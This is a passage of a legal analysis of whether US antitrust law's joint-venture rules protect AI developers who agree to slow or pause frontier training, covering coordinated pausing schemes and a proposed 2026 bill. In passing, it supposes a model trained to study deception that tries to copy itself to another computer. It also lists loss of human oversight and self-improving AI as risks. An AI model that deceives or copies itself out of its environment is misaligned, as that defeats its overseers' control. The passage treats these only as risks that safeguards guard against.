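Slowing down is not one of the seven listed purposes. Developers could answer that their purpose is alignment research, since Amodei wants to use the extra time for it. That fairly describes the research, but the promise to slow down must still fall outside every exclusion.

Exclusion (3)(B) covers any agreement "to restrict or require participation" by a party in "other research and development activities". Training a more capable model is research and development, and it is "other" research because each company does it outside the venture. The exclusion applies to partial limits as well as a complete halt. If three developers promised that none would use more than twice the computing power of its last training run, they could all still train new models, but the promise would restrict that training.

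This exclusion is older than most of the others on the list. The amendment notes in the U.S. Code (2022) show that in 1993 Congress changed only how (3)(B) refers to the party concerned. The definition has therefore excluded limits on a partner's separate research since 1984, when the law covered only research and development, so developers cannot argue that Congress had only production in mind.

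The misappropriation exception in (3) covers only restrictions narrower than a slowdown. If OpenAI's engineers spent three months studying a secret Anthropic training method, the contract could keep those engineers off a competing project for a while afterwards. A slowdown would restrict everyone at both companies, including people who had never seen the secret.

The exception protects only the venture's own results and information that a party "contributed" to the venture, so it would not cover Claude or Gemini unless their owners contributed them. This limits another argument developers might use to connect the slowdown to theft. Chinese laboratories copy American models through distillation, and training fewer powerful models would leave them less to copy. Even if the owners contributed their existing models, not building new ones would be a remarkably broad way to protect them.

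Exclusion (6) covers agreements restricting production outside the venture. An agreement to make fewer commercial models, or to cap the computing power each company uses to serve customers, is a clear example. Training is slightly harder to classify, because a half-trained model may not yet be a product. This doesn't help the developers, since training that doesn't resemble production looks more like research and development, to which (3)(B) applies. Neither exclusion has an exception for safety.

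A rule about how companies do their research is a closer case. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legislation that would include "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement". Suppose three developers privately adopted such a limit by promising that a human would approve every experiment their AI systems designed. They could argue that (3)(B) does not apply because each still participates in the same research as before. A court might accept this, but the promise would probably still fall outside the Act's definition of a joint venture. It concerns how each company runs its own laboratory, which is not a joint study, and if the laboratory is building a commercial model, the promise also involves production outside the venture.

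### Stopping a joint project

Partners may stop their own joint work whenever they like, because exclusion (3)(B) applies to "other" research and (6) makes an exception for "the production by such venture". Suppose two developers train a model together to study how deception develops. Their contract could require them to stop if the model tries to copy itself to another computer, and to wait until scientists from both companies agree to restart. The project, including the halt, plainly qualifies as a joint venture under the Act.

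The partners could probably also keep a dangerous training method they discovered together out of their separate laboratories. Exclusion (3)(A) does not cover the venture's own results, and the exception in (3) allows the partners to protect those results from misuse. It is doubtful that they could ban the method's use in commercial models, because such a ban looks like a condition on a licence but also restricts production outside the venture.

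In theory, the leading developers could train all their next models in one joint venture and set whatever pace they wanted. But each could still train a competing model outside the venture, and a promise not to would fall under the exclusions in (3)(B) and (6). The plan would therefore work only as long as no developer wanted to get ahead of the others.

### Four ways to organise a pause

Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett proposed a more detailed scheme in *Coordinated pausing* (2023). As Felstead describes it, developers test their models for dangerous capabilities. When a model fails, its developer stops working on it and notifies the others, who stop work on similar models. Work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds. Alaga and Schuett considered four versions:

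| Version | Does the pause fit the definition? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Voluntary:** each developer decides for itself, under public pressure | No, but it does not need to | The developers have not agreed to pause |
| **By agreement:** developers promise each other to pause | Outside | It restricts other research under (3)(B) and outside production under (6) |
| **Shared auditor:** one auditor tests all the models, and a failure triggers pauses | Outside, though the joint testing plainly qualifies | The same two exclusions apply to the pause |
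| **Required by law:** the government makes developers test and pause | No, but it does not need to | Obeying a law is not an agreement between competitors |

The voluntary version still requires developers to exchange information. If a developer warns the others about a dangerous test result and adds that it will stop training for six months, it reveals its production plans. The others do not need those plans to test their own models, so exclusion (5) would apply to that part of the message.

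If developers agreed to a pause, they would have to monitor each other and punish cheating. Felstead points out that the features that make a pause effective also establish that an agreement exists and what its terms are.

If developers shared an auditor, each could sign a contract with the auditor and none with its rivals. Felstead finds this easier to defend under ordinary antitrust law, though one company's failed test would still stop another company's work. Contracting separately doesn't change how the Act's definition of a joint venture applies. If Google signs, it is a party to a venture with the auditor, and a clause that makes it stop training restricts its other research.

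Felstead thinks a legal requirement would be the cleanest solution but also the least likely in the near term. Amodei's November proposals are the closest to this because he asks for legislation. Even under such a law, developers who promised each other a longer pause than it required would be making a separate agreement.

### Research on how to pause

A pause that nobody can verify is unlikely to last, since each company would suspect the others of training in secret. The Anthropic Institute also wanted it to be clear what would trigger any pause, what would end it and who would decide. Developers can study all these questions together without agreeing to pause.

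Two developers could test whether an outsider can tell if a data centre is training a new model or just answering customers' questions. They could rent 1,000 chips and run 100 trials, some with training and some with ordinary chatbot traffic. A separate team would see only the electricity use and network traffic, and would guess which was which. This is experimentation under purpose (A), and building a better detector from the results would fit (B) or (C). If the developers sign a contract, the study plainly qualifies as a joint venture. With rented chips, they also wouldn't need to show each other records of their real training runs, which exclusion (5) would allow only if the study reasonably required it.

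If the companies used the finished detector to police a pause, they would be exchanging information about their separate production to enforce a restriction that the Act's definition of a joint venture excludes. They could hardly claim that a research venture required that exchange. But they could publish the method, and a government could use it to enforce a law.

They could also study what should trigger a pause, for example by measuring how much of a research project an AI system can do without help. Purpose (A) covers the measurements, but a promise to stop at a particular score would be part of the pause and therefore outside the Act.

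### What Congress could change

Felstead suggested in 2025 that Congress could model a new law on existing frameworks for information sharing and joint research. The NCRPA is an obvious candidate for amendment, but adding "AI safety research" to its listed purposes would add little to what purposes (A) to (F) already cover, and a slowdown would remain excluded. To cover a slowdown, Congress would have to add an exception to exclusions (3)(B) and (6), and to (2) if it also wanted to cover delayed releases. Even then, section 4302 would not protect a slowdown without a contract.

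A bill introduced on 23 July 2026 takes a different approach and protects cooperation against particular dangers. Senators Adam Schiff, a Democrat, and Jim Banks, a Republican, sponsored the Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act with Representatives Bob Latta, a Republican, and George Whitesides, a Democrat. According to Just Security, it covers six risks:

- China, Russia, North Korea or Iran weaponising or stealing AI, including by distillation, in a way that significantly threatens national security
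- AI that helps someone develop cyber weapons for attack, or nuclear, radiological, chemical or biological ones
- Some serious dangers to critical infrastructure
- A substantial loss of people's ability to oversee AI or switch it off
- AI that improves itself in a way that creates one of these risks
- Weak security that creates one of these risks, or that one of the four countries exploits

The bill would protect companies that share information or help each other address these risks. Unlike the NCRPA, it would also protect agreements to delay developing or releasing a model.

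To claim the protection, a company facing a lawsuit would have to prove that it acted in good faith and only to address a covered risk. It would also need internal controls on how it used anything it received from competitors, and it would have to notify the Justice Department before a coordinated delay. The department could still ask a court to stop conduct that violated antitrust law. A court could also stop good-faith conduct that was likely to make the risks worse.

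Amodei's proposed slowdown would fit the risks the bill covers fairly well, since he is worried about self-improving AI and loss of control. The exclusive-purpose requirement would be harder to meet. He wrote that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage", and a plaintiff would quote that phrase. He may only have meant that no company would fall behind by being careful, but a company being sued would have to prove that. A cautious lawyer might therefore advise against a slowdown even if the bill became law.

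Neither chamber appears to have voted on the bill by early December 2026. Its sponsors evidently thought that coordinated delays needed new protection, which is consistent with the NCRPA's exclusions. But a court would give an unpassed bill very little weight in interpreting a law passed in 1984 and amended in 1993.

### The argument over an exemption

Supporters of new protection argue that a company that slows down alone loses ground to competitors, so each keeps going even if all would prefer a slower race. Felstead cites the Future of Life Institute's 2023 open letter, which called for a six-month pause. It attracted tens of thousands of signatures, but no laboratory paused. Anthropic's recent delay shows that a company can sometimes slow down alone, but not that it could sustain a slowdown for a year or two.

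An article in Just Security argues that Congress has to act because guidance from federal agencies would not stop private plaintiffs or claims under state law, and September's lawsuit supports that argument. The writers helped develop the idea for the bill and advised its sponsors, so their confidence that companies would be very unlikely to abuse it deserves some caution.

Opponents distrust the companies' motives. Law360 reported that Ferguson, the FTC chair, doubts their sincerity and that the Trump administration called their request for an exemption "moat-digging", business slang for building barriers against competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, called the request "a ruse". Senator Josh Hawley told a hearing that there was "no world" in which he would give such powerful companies an exemption to collaborate.

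The "moat-digging" charge is weak if only the leaders have to slow down, because smaller developers then get a chance to catch up. It is much stronger if the leaders write rules that also bind newcomers, or use a pause to protect their profits from each other. In that case their customers would lose the better and cheaper models that competition might have produced.

Ferguson's doubt is harder to answer. A company can consistently ask for both regulation and an exemption, since it might want the exemption now and regulation later. But if Congress required every developer to slow down, none would need permission to agree on it, so a company that sincerely wants regulation should need an exemption only until the law takes effect. That could take a long time, because the president rejected calls for regulation in September.

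Some of the experts the U.S. Chamber of Commerce consulted shared this distrust. One thought the major developers had already shown that their incentives did not favour safety, and wanted regulation in advance instead of an exemption. Another thought any explicit coordination needed an exemption or guidance to avoid a "slippery slope".

The developers disagree about what legal protection they need. Amodei asked for a waiver for conversations, which is narrower than the broad exemption that Law360 reported AI companies were seeking, and Altman wanted to start without either. Both have a point, because the need for a waiver depends on the conversation. Discussions among their scientists already qualify under purposes (A) and (F) if the companies sign a contract to study how to verify a slowdown. But the Act does not protect chief executives who meet to decide how much each company will slow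 down, because they are negotiating a restriction on each other's research and production.
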